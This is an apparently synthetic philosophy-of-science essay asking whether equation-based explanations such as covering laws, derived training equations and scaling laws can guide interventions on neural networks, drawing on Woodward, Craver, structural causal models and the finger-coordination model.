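# Can equation-based explanations of neural network behaviour support intervention?

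## What counts as an equation-based explanation and as an intervention

An equation-based explanation derives a behaviour from a mathematical relation among variables, together with the particular conditions of the case. Astronomers explain an eclipse by putting the positions and speeds of the earth and the moon into the laws of motion and calculating where the shadow falls. A mechanistic explanation instead names a system's parts, their activities and their organisation, and shows how these produce the behaviour, as when a watchmaker explains a stopped watch by pointing to a broken spring. Some philosophers think that only mechanistic explanations are much use for changing things. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, argue that knowing a mechanism, unlike knowing a law, shows where one can manipulate and control a phenomenon.

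Artificial neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image recognition, are an unusual test of that claim. People wrote the networks' equations, so researchers don't have to infer them from observation as a physicist or biologist would. But a network's behaviour also depends on millions or billions of numbers set during training, and those numbers have no fixed, readable meaning.

A developer may predict quite accurately how often the next model will give wrong answers and still not know what to change to make it give fewer. The same problem faces someone who wants to stop a model from producing one kind of harmful output without making the rest of its behaviour worse. Whether equations help depends on the kind of equation and the kind of change, so both need to be defined.

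### A law, some conditions and a deduction

*Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) sets out the standard account of explanation by laws. In its first example, someone plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water, and the mercury column drops for a moment, then rises swiftly. The explanation combines particular conditions (the thermometer is a glass tube partly full of mercury, and it is now in hot water) with general laws about how glass and mercury expand with heat, and the fact that glass conducts heat poorly. The drop and the rise can be deduced from these. The glass warms first and expands, which leaves more room inside, so the mercury sinks. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands considerably more than glass does, and the level rises.

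This is a covering-law explanation, which explains a phenomenon by deducing it from a law and initial conditions. Hempel and Oppenheim called the laws and conditions together the *explanans*, and the sentence describing the phenomenon the *explanandum*. For an explanation to be sound, they held, the explanandum must follow logically from the explanans, the derivation must require the laws, the explanans must be testable by experiment or observation, and its statements must be true.

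None of these requirements concerns what anyone could change, but Hempel and Oppenheim still expected explanation to bring control as well as prediction. They held that explanation and prediction have the same logical form and differ only in whether the phenomenon is already known when someone carries out the deduction. They valued explanation because general laws help people to anticipate events and "to control, at least to some extent, the changes in our environment". The idea that laws give prediction without control came later.

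In the thermometer case the laws are in words, but an equation can fill the same place. Zednik (2011), in *The Nature of Dynamical Explanation*, discusses a well-known case from the study of movement. A person who wags both index fingers in parallel, like windscreen wipers, can keep this up at low speed. At high speed the fingers slip into a mirror-image pattern, both pointing inward and then both outward. The Haken–Kelso–Bunz model covers this with a single differential equation:

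$$\frac{d\varphi}{dt} = -a \sin\varphi - 2b \sin 2\varphi$$

Here φ is the phase difference between the fingers (0° for the mirror-image pattern, 180° for the parallel one), and the ratio b/a falls as the fingers speed up. Both patterns are stable when b/a is above 0.25, but only the mirror-image pattern is stable below that. The equation has no terms for muscles or nerves, yet we can use it to predict which pattern the fingers will settle into from their speed and starting phase.

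Zednik classes this as a covering-law explanation, but the article's main point is that other differential equations in cognitive science describe the working parts of a mechanism. So the term "equation-based" includes covering-law explanations and can include mechanistic ones.

### Setting a value as opposed to observing it

Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, defines an intervention on a variable X, with respect to a second variable Y, as an outside process that changes X in such a way that any change in Y occurs entirely through the change in X.

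Woodward spells this out in four conditions. The intervention must change X and be the only cause of that change. The hypothesis under test must predict that Y will change as a result, because otherwise the experiment doesn't test it. The intervention must affect Y only through X, without changing Y's other causes or how they affect Y. It must also be uncorrelated with those other causes.

A drug trial can fail either of the last two conditions. If patients learn that they are getting the drug and recover because they feel hopeful, their hope is a route to recovery that bypasses the drug. If the patients who get the drug were healthier to begin with, the treatment is correlated with another cause of recovery. Steps on the path from X to Y violate neither condition. If the drug works by killing a bacterium, the bacterium's death is part of how X produces Y.

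Woodward's barometer example shows why the definition has to be so strict. Suppose that in some region atmospheric pressure is the only cause of both storms and a barometer's reading, so that a fall in pressure lowers the needle and brings a storm. Someone who *observes* a low reading can then predict a storm. Now suppose that an experimenter chooses "high" or "low" with a random number generator, moves the needle to that value and nails it in place. The reading no longer depends on the pressure and has no effect on storms, so the rule "low reading, then storm" can't be used to prevent them, even though it predicts them well when the needle moves freely.

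Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, writes P(Y = y | do(X = x)) for the probability that Y takes the value y when someone sets X to x, and contrasts it with the ordinary conditional probability P(Y = y | X = x), which applies when someone merely observes that X is x. For the barometer, the probability of a storm given a low reading is high, while the probability given do(low reading) is just the usual frequency of storms. No amount of data on undisturbed weather is enough to calculate the second probability. Pearl makes the same point about medicine, where records of which symptoms go with which diseases are not enough to determine whether curing the symptom would cure the disease without an experiment or an assumption about causes.

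Some relations do survive intervention. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, links the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. If someone heats a gas in a rigid container, the pressure rises by the amount the law predicts. Woodward calls such a relation *invariant*, meaning that it keeps holding when people deliberately change its variables or the surrounding conditions. Invariance comes in degrees, and a relation may hold over only some ranges of changes. The barometer rule holds through many irrelevant changes in the background but fails under the relevant one, when someone moves the needle.

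Woodward adds that the intervention need only be possible in principle. The relation must correctly describe what would happen if the change took place. Laws in astronomy cover many changes that people cannot make. With neural networks, nearly all the changes an equation covers can be made in practice, because a programmer can overwrite nearly every number in the network.

### Structural causal models

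In a structural causal model each variable has its own equation, and an intervention replaces one equation and leaves the others as they were. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill. Let the gas level, the flame and the state of the meat each run from 0 to 3, where 0 means no gas, no flame and raw meat. With the igniter pressed and the meat on the grill, the model comes down to three equations:

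- Gas level = knob setting
- Flame = gas level
- Meat = flame

If the knob is turned to 3, the meat ends up at 3, well done. If someone then intervenes on the flame and holds it at 1 by some other means (the encyclopedia suggests kerosene and a match), we calculate the result by replacing the second equation with "Flame = 1" and keeping the other two. The meat comes out at 1, rare, and the gas level stays at 3, because the flame affects the meat but not the gas. Ordinary algebra has no such direction, so reading "Flame = gas level" as algebra would let us conclude from a flame of 1 that the gas level had also dropped to 1, which is false when the flame comes from kerosene.

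A set of equations can describe an undisturbed system correctly and still be wrong about interventions. The following example adds numbers to one from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*. Suppose a model consists of Y = 2X and Z = X + 3Y. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Z = 7X, so a second model could consist of Y = 2X and Z = 7X. Both models give the same Y and Z for every value of X, so no observation of the undisturbed system can tell them apart. But if X is 1 and someone sets Y to 0, Z becomes 1 in the first model and stays at 7 in the second, where Z doesn't depend on Y. The substitution is valid algebra, but it removes the information about how Y affects Z.

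### How a neural network computes and learns

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz, 2024) describes supervised learning, one important way of building such a network. Researchers collect a dataset of inputs with their correct outputs, such as pictures of animals labelled with the animals' names. Training then adjusts the numbers inside the network until its outputs match the correct ones as closely as possible. Researchers usually keep back part of the dataset, called the test set, to check that the network also does well on inputs it wasn't trained on.

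The smallest useful example has one input x and two adjustable numbers, w₁ and w₂:

- h = max(0, w₁x)
- y = w₂h

The adjustable numbers are the *weights*, also called parameters. Training sets them, and they stay fixed afterwards. The intermediate result h is an *activation*, which changes with the input. Computing the output from the input using these formulas is called the *forward pass*. With w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3, an input of 1 gives h = 2 and an output of 6. Weights of 1 and 6 would give the same outputs, which suggests that single weights are hard to interpret. Large networks repeat this pattern through many layers, each with thousands of activations.

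Training needs a measure of error, the *loss*. Suppose the correct output for an input of 1 is 4, and take half the squared error as the loss: ½(6 − 4)² = 2. The basic training rule, gradient descent, is

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta^{(t)})$$

where θ stands for all the weights, t counts the updates, L is the loss, and η (eta) is the *learning rate*, a small number that fixes the length of each step. The gradient ∇L is a list with one slope for each weight. It records how steeply the loss rises when that weight increases a little. Since each weight moves against its slope, the loss goes down, as long as the steps are small enough.

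In the example, the slope is 6 for w₁ and 4 for w₂. With a learning rate of 0.01, the weights move to 1.94 and 2.96, and the output falls from 6 to about 5.74, a little closer to 4. Training repeats this step, often millions of times, starting from random weights. The settings that people choose for this process are called *hyperparameters*. They include the learning rate, the width of the network (how many activations each layer has) and the batch size (how many examples go into each update).

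Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that "nothing about the learning process is hidden". They call the training formulas the "equations of motion", a term from physics. Researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient at every step. They see the difficulty as complexity, because all the weights influence one another's updates in ways that depend on the hyperparameters and on data that nobody has managed to characterise simply.

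The forward pass also has the form of a structural causal model. Each activation has its own equation in terms of earlier ones, and an experimenter can replace the equation for an activation h with a number and run the rest of the calculation. A researcher may find an activation that is high whenever a network labels a picture "dog". The label may depend on that activation, or both may depend on something earlier in the network, as the barometer needle and the storm both depend on the pressure. Overwriting the activation, like nailing the needle in place, is a way to find out which.

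### Three kinds of equation and five things to change

There are three kinds of equations about neural networks. *Exact equations*, such as y = w₂h or the gradient-descent rule, define the forward pass and the training updates. They hold because the computer carries them out.

A *derived equation* is a simpler one that someone obtains mathematically from the exact ones, under stated assumptions or in a limit. Take the two-weight network again, with its single training example (input 1, correct output 4). Assume that both weights start equal and positive, and that the steps are so small that training runs smoothly. Write p for the product w₁w₂, which is also the output for an input of 1. The update rule then reduces to

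$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2p\,(4 - p)$$

with time t measured as the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate. If p starts near zero, it hardly moves at first, then grows quickly, then levels off at 4. One variable has taken the place of two, and the equation holds as far as the assumptions do.

A *fitted law* is a formula whose constants come from measurements of many networks or training runs. Researchers train networks of different sizes, measure the loss of each on test data and fit a curve to the results. A common form is L = E + A/N^α, where L is the loss, N is the number of weights, and E, A and α are estimated from the data. Formulas of this type are called scaling laws. In their survey, Simon and colleagues similarly separate exactly solvable settings and simplifying limits, such as infinite width, from "simple empirical laws", which include scaling laws, Hooke's law for springs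 and Ohm's law for electric currents.

An equation's kind depends on how someone arrived at it, so its kind can change. Hempel and Oppenheim mention Galileo's law of falling bodies, which physicists can deduce from Newton's laws and the earth's mass and radius. Researchers could likewise find a derivation for a scaling law.

An intervention could change any of five things. For each, the table gives an example from a large network and the same kind of change in the two-weight network, whose weights start at 2 and 3. The last column shows the output for an input of 1, except in the first row, where the input changes.

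| Target | In a large network | In the two-weight network | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Rewording a question to a chatbot | x goes from 1 to 2 | 12 instead of 6 |
| Activations | Overwriting some values in one layer during a forward pass | h held at 0 | 0 instead of 6 |
| Weights | Editing some of the stored numbers after training | w₂ goes from 3 to 1 | 2 instead of 6 |
| Hyperparameters | Training with a higher learning rate | η goes from 0.01 to 0.1 | 3.64 instead of 5.74, after one update |
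| Training data | Removing a type of document before training | Correct answer goes from 4 to 8 | 6.26 instead of 5.74, after one update |

The first three changes act on an already trained network. Changing the input affects one run, overwriting an activation has an effect only while the overwriting continues, and editing a weight affects every later run that uses it. Hyperparameters and training data affect behaviour only through training, which changes all the weights together. Räz draws a matching distinction between explanations of an output that use only the trained network and those that also use the training procedure.

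Changes to training also make it easiest to break Woodward's conditions without noticing. Suppose a team doubles its training data and still goes through the whole dataset ten times. The network now gets twice as many updates, so any improvement may come from the extra data or the extra updates. To intervene on the data alone, the team would have to hold the number of updates fixed.

An equation may also not cover a given change. The scaling law above has a term for the number of weights but none for any activation, so it can't predict the effect of holding h at 0. The derived equation for p covers a change in the starting weights, provided the two weights stay equal. If only w₁ changes, they are no longer equal, and the correct equation is dp/dt = (w₁² + w₂²)(4 − p). The exact equations contain every quantity in the table and give the right result for all five changes, but only if someone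 runs the whole calculation. For a large network, that means training it again whenever the change is to a hyperparameter or the data.

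## Philosophical arguments about whether laws license control

Millière and Buckner contrast mechanistic explanations with covering-law explanations and with models that merely redescribe a phenomenon. They write that mechanistic explanations reveal opportunities for control "in a way that descriptive or law-based explanations do not", because a mechanism shows how causes inside the system produce the phenomenon, while a law only states a pattern that the phenomenon fits. For example, someone who opens a mechanical clock can find the wheel that drives the hands and stop it, but even an accurate table of where the hands point at each hour would not help them do this.

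If the claim holds without exception, people can use scaling laws and derived equations to forecast a network's behaviour, but to change that behaviour they have to look for the network's parts.

### The claim in interpretability research

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain trained neural networks by finding the internal parts that produce their behaviour. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) count support for intervention as a key virtue of mechanistic explanations, because someone who knows which parts produce a behaviour can see how to change it.

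Williams and colleagues also doubt that a network has one correct division into parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organs or molecules depending on the question, and researchers may likewise need one division of a network to control its outputs and another to detect deception. Williams and colleagues would judge each division by how well it helps researchers understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene. An equation in a few coarse variables could conceivably meet that standard without dividing the network into parts at all.

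Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, want researchers to study a trained network as biologists study an organism. Researchers would break a behaviour down into simpler functions, assign each function to a part of the network, and then rebuild the whole to check the result. This is laborious, but Kästner and Crook expect it to improve prediction and, through "surgical interventions", control.

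Kästner and Crook use CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, as an example. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests did not reveal this weakness. Researchers later found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures and to written words, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict. Kästner and Crook add that identifying the label as the influential part of the picture would not have explained why CLIP relied on it.

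The strictest standard comes from Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They count an explanation as part of the field only if it concerns the network itself rather than the software around it, refers to real entities, can be falsified, and is "causal-mechanistic", meaning that it traces an unbroken chain from cause to effect. They contrast such explanations with *nomological* ones, which appeal to general laws, as when a linguist explains the structure of a language by the laws of universal grammar. They mean this standard to define the field, and don't claim that other explanations are useless. They also admit that knowing every weight and formula in a network isn't enough to predict or control it easily.

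All three works draw on an older literature about explanation, and that is where the arguments against laws began.

### A flagpole and its shadow

A vertical flagpole of height h stands on level ground, and the sun is at an angle θ above the horizon. Because light travels in straight lines, the length s of the shadow is

$$s = \frac{h}{\tan\theta}$$

When the sun is at 45°, a ten-metre pole casts a ten-metre shadow. We can derive the shadow's length from the pole's height, the sun's angle and the laws of optics. This derivation has the form that Hempel and Oppenheim required of an explanation, and it explains the shadow's length.

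But the equation can be rearranged to h = s tan θ, so we can deduce from a ten-metre shadow and the same angle that the pole is ten metres tall. Although this deduction is valid and uses the same law and true premises, nobody would accept that the shadow's length explains the pole's height, which was set by whoever built it.

The pole's height and the shadow's length can each be deduced from the other, but changing the shadow does not change the pole. If someone saws two metres off the ten-metre pole, the shadow shrinks to eight metres. If someone instead shines a lamp on the last two metres of the shadow, so that only eight metres stay dark, the pole is still ten metres tall.

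Woodward discusses a related example from the philosopher Wesley Salmon. All men who regularly take birth control pills fail to get pregnant. Mr Jones is a man who regularly takes them, so Mr Jones fails to get pregnant. This is also a valid deduction from a true generalisation, but Mr Jones wouldn't get pregnant without the pills either. The generalisation cites a condition that has no effect on the outcome, rather than getting cause and effect the wrong way round.

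The philosopher Philip Kitcher tried to rule out such cases while keeping deduction at the centre of explanation. He held that good explanations derive many facts from a few patterns of argument, and that the most economical set of patterns contains none that derive the heights of objects from their shadows. In *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, Hitchcock and Woodward (2003) reply that this leaves Kitcher with a dilemma. If a less unifying derivation explains nothing, then Galileo's law of falling bodies explains nothing, because Newton's laws unify more. If it merely explains less well, then the pills still explain, though poorly, why Jones isn't pregnant. Hitchcock and Woodward ask instead whether intervening on the condition cited in an explanation would change the outcome.

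These examples show that being able to deduce something from a law is not enough to control it. Laws can still guide interventions, though, since someone who wants a longer shadow can use the flagpole equation to work out how tall to build the pole.

The same mistake is easy to make with a scaling law. Take L = E + A/N^α again, and suppose (the constants are invented) that E = 2, A = 100 and α = ½. A network with a million weights (N) then has a loss (L) of 2.1. Solving for N gives

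$$N = \left(\frac{100}{L-2}\right)^2$$

so we can infer from a loss of 2.1 that the network has a million weights. If a team now trains that network for longer and brings its loss down to 2.05, the rearranged formula gives four million weights. The network still has a million.

### The charge of mere description

Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, objects to a different failing, which is that some models reproduce a system's behaviour but contain nothing about what produces it. He calls them "phenomenal models" and compares them to complete black boxes. *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations* (Siegel and Craver, 2023) illustrates the problem with an old joke, in which a sleeping pill helps people fall asleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", a grander name for the same effect. A mathematical curve is more exact than that phrase, but using the curve to explain why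 the data follow it is just as circular.

A summary of past behaviour is of limited use for control because it contains no information about what keeps the behaviour going, and so doesn't help predict when it will stop. Woodward quotes an example from the economist Trygve Haavelmo, written in 1944. Someone tests a car on a flat, dry road and measures how its top speed depends on the position of the gas pedal. The resulting formula may be very accurate, and good enough for driving at a chosen speed. But it doesn't explain how the car works inside, and it may fail as soon as any working part changes. Woodward adds that it would also be thrown off by hills, head winds, a different fuel mixture or newly cleaned spark plugs, none of which the formula includes.

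Craver distinguishes an explanatory model from a phenomenal one by asking which is more useful for control and manipulation, according to *When Mechanistic Models Explain Part 1* (2010), a blog post about Craver's work. The post compares Ptolemy's model of the solar system with Newton's. Ptolemy's model accurately describes how the planets appear to move, but engineers who want to send a spacecraft to the outer planets have to use Newton's.

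This example fits Craver's test well, but it is awkward for the claim that laws don't give control. Engineers use Newton's laws, and Newton did not explain how one mass pulls on another across empty space. A mechanist could answer that the Newtonian model still specifies the parts of the solar system and the forces between them. That is fair, but then some models made of laws are also models of mechanisms, which blurs the sharp contrast that Millière and Buckner draw.

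Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, turned the objection into a requirement. They argue that a mathematical model in neuroscience explains a phenomenon only if it plausibly maps onto the underlying mechanism. Its variables should correspond to the mechanism's components, or to their properties, activities or organisation, and the mathematical dependencies between the variables should correspond to causal relations between the components. They examine the finger-coordination model, among other cases. Siegel and Craver stress that critics have exaggerated the requirement. A model needn't include every detail of the mechanism, and adding details doesn't always make it explain more.

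A two-weight network like the one used earlier shows how the mapping matters for control. With weights of 2 and 3, its exact equations are h = max(0, 2x) and y = 3h. For positive inputs, we can shorten them to y = 6x. The short formula omits h, so we can't use it to work out what happens if an experimenter overwrites h with 0. We can with the exact equations, because h corresponds to a number that the computer actually calculates. The short formula still correctly predicts that doubling a positive x will double y, so a formula that fails the mapping requirement can support some interventions.

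### Invariance without universal laws

Woodward proposes asking whether a generalisation is invariant under intervention, rather than whether it is a law. Being a law is neither necessary nor sufficient for this invariance.

Being a law is neither sufficient nor necessary for a relation to support intervention. Some laws can't guide an intervention because they don't relate a change in one quantity to a change in another. An example is the law that no material object can accelerate from below the speed of light to above it, which is as secure as any in physics. A relation that is local and has exceptions can still hold under the interventions that matter. For instance, no physicist would call the formula relating a car's gas pedal to its speed a law of nature, but drivers rely on it every day to control their cars within its range. Woodward accepts that we can use this formula to explain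 the car's speed, although the explanation is shallow.

To be useful for control, a relation also has to hold when someone changes the variables in the relation itself. Stability under some background changes isn't enough, because nearly every true statement has it. In another of Woodward's examples, all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on 8 January 1999 are dimes. This generalisation would still hold after changes elsewhere, such as a shift in the position of Mars or a new government in China, but dropping a penny into the pocket wouldn't turn the penny into a dime.

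So there is a threshold, which the rule about Clinton's pocket fails to reach, and above the threshold there are degrees. Woodward compares the ideal gas law with the van der Waals equation, which for one mole of gas is

$$\left(P + \frac{a}{V^2}\right)(V - b) = RT$$

In the van der Waals equation, a reflects the attraction between the molecules and b their size. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin in a 25-litre vessel, this equation and the ideal gas law both give a pressure of about one bar, differing by less than half a per cent. In a quarter of a litre, the ideal gas law gives about 100 bar and the van der Waals equation about 62. The ideal gas law fails here because the molecules are so close together that their size and attraction matter. In Woodward's terms, the van der Waals equation is more invariant, because it holds wherever the ideal gas law holds and in some other conditions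 too.

One objection to this account is that it is circular, because Woodward defines an intervention in causal terms (for example, it must not affect the outcome by another route) and then uses interventions to define causation. He concedes that the definition doesn't reduce causation to anything simpler, but denies that the circle is vicious. To test whether X affects Y, an experimenter needs to know about other causal relations, such as whether the method of changing X also acts on Y directly, but doesn't already need to know whether X affects Y. I think this defence succeeds, but it means that nobody can tell from an equation alone that it is invariant without doing an experiment or having causal knowledge from another source.

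### Explanatory depth

Hitchcock and Woodward connect degrees of invariance to the difference between deep and shallow explanations. Suppose that the height Y of a plant depends on the amounts of water X₁ and fertiliser X₂ that it receives:

$$Y = a_1X_1 + a_2X_2 + U$$

where U stands for unknown sources of error. This is nothing like a law of nature. But if an extra litre of water really would add about a₁ to the plant's height, the equation explains something, and a gardener can act on it. A theory of the physiology of growth would explain more, because it would still hold in conditions where the simple sum breaks down, such as a flood. Mechanisms therefore get credit on this account too, and they get it for being more invariant.

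Hitchcock and Woodward list seven ways in which one generalisation can be more invariant than another, and several matter for control. One is whether the relation holds for every change in some neighbourhood of the actual values. They construct a version of Galileo's law that is correct at a few chosen heights and wrong everywhere in between, and compare it to a broken watch that is right twice a day. A flexible curve that passes through a few measurements can likewise be wrong between them.

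The effect of changing a variable can also depend on how someone changes it. A plant that gets a whole season's water on the last day won't grow as tall as one that gets the same total spread over weekly waterings. Total water is a cause of height, but it is too coarse a variable to predict the effect of every way of changing it. An equation that uses the weekly amounts instead is better.

They regard turning a background condition into a variable as perhaps the most fundamental improvement. Galileo's law for falling bodies near the earth's surface is h = 4.9t², with height in metres and time in seconds, so an object takes two seconds to fall 19.6 metres. On Mars the same fall takes about 3.3 seconds, which we couldn't work out from Galileo's law. Newton's laws include the mass and radius of the planet, so they cover both cases and show what Galileo's law depends on.

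A generalisation can cover more cases without holding under more interventions. Hitchcock and Woodward imagine two circuits of nerve cells, one found in animals from snails to humans and the other in a single species of snail. The generalisations about the widespread circuit apply to far more animals, but they may hold under exactly the same interventions as those about the rare one. Similarly, a formula that fits hundreds of neural networks might not hold for one of them after someone changes that network.

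In biology and the social sciences, simple generalisations taken straight from data are often more accurate within their own range than deeper theories. A gardener who only wants to know whether to add a litre of water may do better with an equation fitted to data than with plant physiology.

### The gas law and the burst balloon

In *Explanation in Neurobiology*, Woodward (2014) applied this approach to the dispute with the mechanists. In the published version, which Siegel and Craver quote, he argues that a model can explain without being mechanistic if it correctly describes what depends on what. The philosopher Michael Rescorla made a similar argument using the ideal gas law, which doesn't describe molecules. He argues that because mechanists require every explanation to describe a mechanism, they must deny that the gas law explains anything, which is absurd.

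Siegel and Craver answer that the first step is false. They imagine that Anna heats a helium balloon with a hair dryer until it pops. If the gas warms from 20°C to 50°C at roughly constant pressure, the gas law gives an increase in volume of about 10 per cent, which is enough to burst a balloon that is already nearly full. The law and Anna's use of the hair dryer together help explain why the balloon popped. The law can also be used to work out what would have happened otherwise. With half as much heating, the gas would have expanded about half as much, and with cooling, the balloon would have shrunk. Someone could use this knowledge to burst a balloon, or to keep one from bursting, without knowing that gases consist of molecules.

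Now suppose someone asks why gases expand when heated. The gas law can't explain this, because it only states that fact precisely. The answer has to mention the molecules, which move faster in a warmer gas and strike the balloon's rubber harder, so it stretches until the forces on either side balance again.

The two questions call for different kinds of explanation. An *etiological* explanation cites prior causes, while a *constitutive* explanation describes inner workings. In Siegel and Craver's kidney example, an etiological explanation of how the kidney regulates the concentration of the blood might describe its development in the embryo or its evolution, while a constitutive one describes how its parts work together now. Kaplan and Craver's mapping requirement applies only to constitutive explanations. An etiological explanation has to cite a real cause, which a law can do without describing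 a mechanism.

Not every regularity licenses control. High tide regularly follows low tide, but low tide doesn't cause it. Both depend on the moon, so if someone could prevent a low tide and leave everything else as it was, the high tide would still come. Siegel and Craver reject this kind of law for the same reason Woodward does.

Little dispute therefore remains about causes. Siegel and Craver write that leading mechanists, including Craver, David Kaplan and Stuart Glennan, accept interventionism, the view that causes are whatever makes a difference under intervention. These mechanists see mechanistic explanation as an addition to that view. Salmon, an earlier mechanist, denied that the gas law explains, because he thought an explanation must trace an unbroken physical process from cause to effect. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's demand for a causal chain without gaps is closer to Salmon's position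 than to Craver's, so some interpretability researchers have adopted a standard that many mechanists have since relaxed.

The distinction also clarifies the CLIP example. The model called the apple a phone because someone had stuck a label on it, and the remedy is to take the label off. Explaining why labels have that effect on CLIP involves the neurons that respond to both pictures and words. Kästner and Crook are right that the label alone doesn't explain this effect, but it does explain the model's mistake, and it supports an intervention.

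Siegel and Craver also object that interventionism, as it stands, doesn't explain how the parts of a mechanism relate to the whole. If surgeons remove a region of the brain and the patient can no longer complete memories from partial cues, the region may still have had nothing to do with memory, because the operation may have caused swelling in the area next to it. If they stimulate a region and the patient reports a complete memory, the stimulation may have spread to neighbouring regions. In both cases the intervention changed the behaviour, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the region is part of the mechanism. Researchers who delete or overwrite parts of a neural network need to rule out similar side effects.

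### How much of the claim survives

The claim that law-based explanations don't offer control is false if taken literally. Prominent mechanists accept the gas law as a counterexample. Millière and Buckner also have weak grounds for rejecting it, because they define causal relations using Woodward's interventionism, under which the gas law and even the gas-pedal formula describe relations that people can exploit.

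Their phrase "in a way that" allows a weaker reading, which is much easier to defend. Someone who knows a mechanism can intervene on its parts, but an equation without terms for those parts gives no guidance about them. The gas-pedal formula, for example, does not help a mechanic adjust the carburettor. This is a serious limitation for neural networks, because people often want to change one behaviour and leave the rest alone, while scaling laws usually describe the overall loss, which combines all the behaviours.

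Knowledge of a mechanism also helps people judge how far to trust a law. People can't tell from the ideal gas law alone that it fails in a quarter-litre vessel, but anyone who knows that molecules take up space and attract one another would expect problems there. Woodward suggested to Siegel and Craver that facts about the mechanism are among the conditions that must hold for a generalisation to be true. They agree, but point out that there are many more such conditions than there are parts of the mechanism, since even a full description of a car's engine, for example, doesn't include head winds.

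An account that lists parts and connections also depends on equations, because without quantities it shows where to intervene but not how large the intervention should be. If Anna knows that faster molecules push harder on the rubber, she can predict that heating will stretch the balloon, but she needs an equation to predict by how much.

### Four conditions for control

Together, these authors' arguments imply that an equation must meet four conditions before anyone can use it to choose an intervention. The following list summarises those conditions, though none of the authors gives it in this form.

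1. *Manipulable variables.* Someone must be able to change the quantity in question. For practical control, a change that is possible only in principle is not enough. The law about the speed of light fails here because it describes no change at all.
2. *Correct causal direction.* The outcome must respond to the variable that someone plans to change. The flagpole equation meets this condition when a builder uses it to lengthen a shadow and fails it when someone uses a shadow to alter a pole.
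3. *Invariance over the planned change.* The relation must keep holding for a change of that size, made in that way and under those conditions. The gas-pedal formula meets this condition on a flat road and fails it on a hill.
4. *Separability.* It must be possible to change one term without disturbing the rest. This comes from Woodward's requirement that an intervention leave the other causes of the outcome alone, and from Haavelmo's remark that the best relations describe some parts of a system whatever happens in the others.

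Separability can fail even when an equation is correct. If someone halves the volume of air in a sealed pump slowly enough to keep its temperature constant, the pressure doubles, as the gas law predicts. If they do it quickly, the air heats up and the pressure rises to about 2.6 times its original value. The gas law still holds throughout, but a prediction that assumed a constant temperature is wrong, because the person meant to change only the volume term and also changed the temperature.

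Derived equations for neural networks often use variables that aren't stored anywhere in the network, so the first condition is less trivial than it looks. In the two-weight network, the only way to set the product p = w₁w₂ is to set the weights. Weights of 2 and 3 give the same p as weights of 1 and 6, but the same training update (correct answer 4, learning rate 0.01) lowers the output from 6 to about 5.74 in the first case and to about 5.26 in the second. As with the plant's water, the effect of setting p to 6 depends on how it is done.

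## Equations tested by intervention in other sciences

Psychologists, physiologists and economists have all tried to use equations to control something. Their results are a better guide to the four conditions than invented examples, because people actually changed the variables and could see whether the equation still held.

### Two moving fingers

Haken, Kelso and Bunz (1985), in *A Theoretical Model of Phase Transitions in Human Hand Movements*, set out to explain why fingers wagging in parallel switch to the mirror-image pattern at high speed, as Kelso had found a few years earlier. Their equation, again, is

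$$\frac{d\varphi}{dt} = -a\sin\varphi - 2b\sin 2\varphi$$

A pattern can persist only where the right-hand side is zero. The right-hand side is zero for both patterns at every speed, since sin φ and sin 2φ are zero at φ = 0 (mirror image) and at φ = π, or 180° (parallel). Whether a pattern lasts therefore depends on what happens after a small disturbance.

Near each of these points the right-hand side is almost a straight line, so we only need its slope. If the slope is negative, a phase difference that is slightly too large shrinks and one that is slightly too small grows, so the fingers return to the pattern. If the slope is positive, they drift away from it. Differentiating the right-hand side gives

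$$\text{slope} = -a\cos\varphi - 4b\cos 2\varphi$$

At φ = 0 the slope is −a − 4b, which is negative for any positive a and b, so the mirror-image pattern is always stable. At φ = π the slope is a − 4b, so the parallel pattern is stable only if b/a is greater than 0.25. This ratio falls as the fingers speed up, so the parallel pattern becomes unstable at some speed.

The table shows how the parallel pattern changes after a 10° disturbance, with a = 1. The last column is calculated from the nearest unstable points, which lie a distance δ from the pattern, where cos δ = a/4b.

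| b/a | Slope at π | Size of the disturbance after one unit of time | Largest disturbance the pattern survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | about 4° | 60° |
| 0.3 | −0.2 | about 8° | 34° |
| 0.2 | +0.2 | about 12°, and growing | none |

John Scholz and Kelso tested the model in 1989. As Meyer (2019) describes the experiment in *Let Me Explain*, they asked people to keep time with a pacing signal and then raised or lowered its frequency. Both patterns were stable at low frequencies, but at high ones the fingers tended to fall into the mirror-image pattern. Fuchs and Kelso (2009) add in *Movement Coordination* that the switch goes only one way, so people who have switched stay in the mirror-image pattern when they slow down again. The equation implies this because the mirror-image pattern is stable at every speed.

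Fuchs and Kelso point out that the equation has consequences beyond these observations. According to the table, the fingers should recover from a small nudge five times more slowly at b/a = 0.3 than at 0.5, although the parallel pattern is stable at both. They should also wander more as the switch approaches, and sometimes switch early when a random fluctuation is large enough. When researchers nudged people's movements at different speeds, recovery did slow down before the switch. *Evolution of Behavioral Attractors With Learning* (Zanone and Kelso, 1992) lists this slowing among the model's confirmed predictions, along with the time that the switch itself takes. A much simpler theory, in which the brain stores a program for each pattern and changes programs above a certain speed, would fit the earlier observations but gives no reason to expect any of these further effects.

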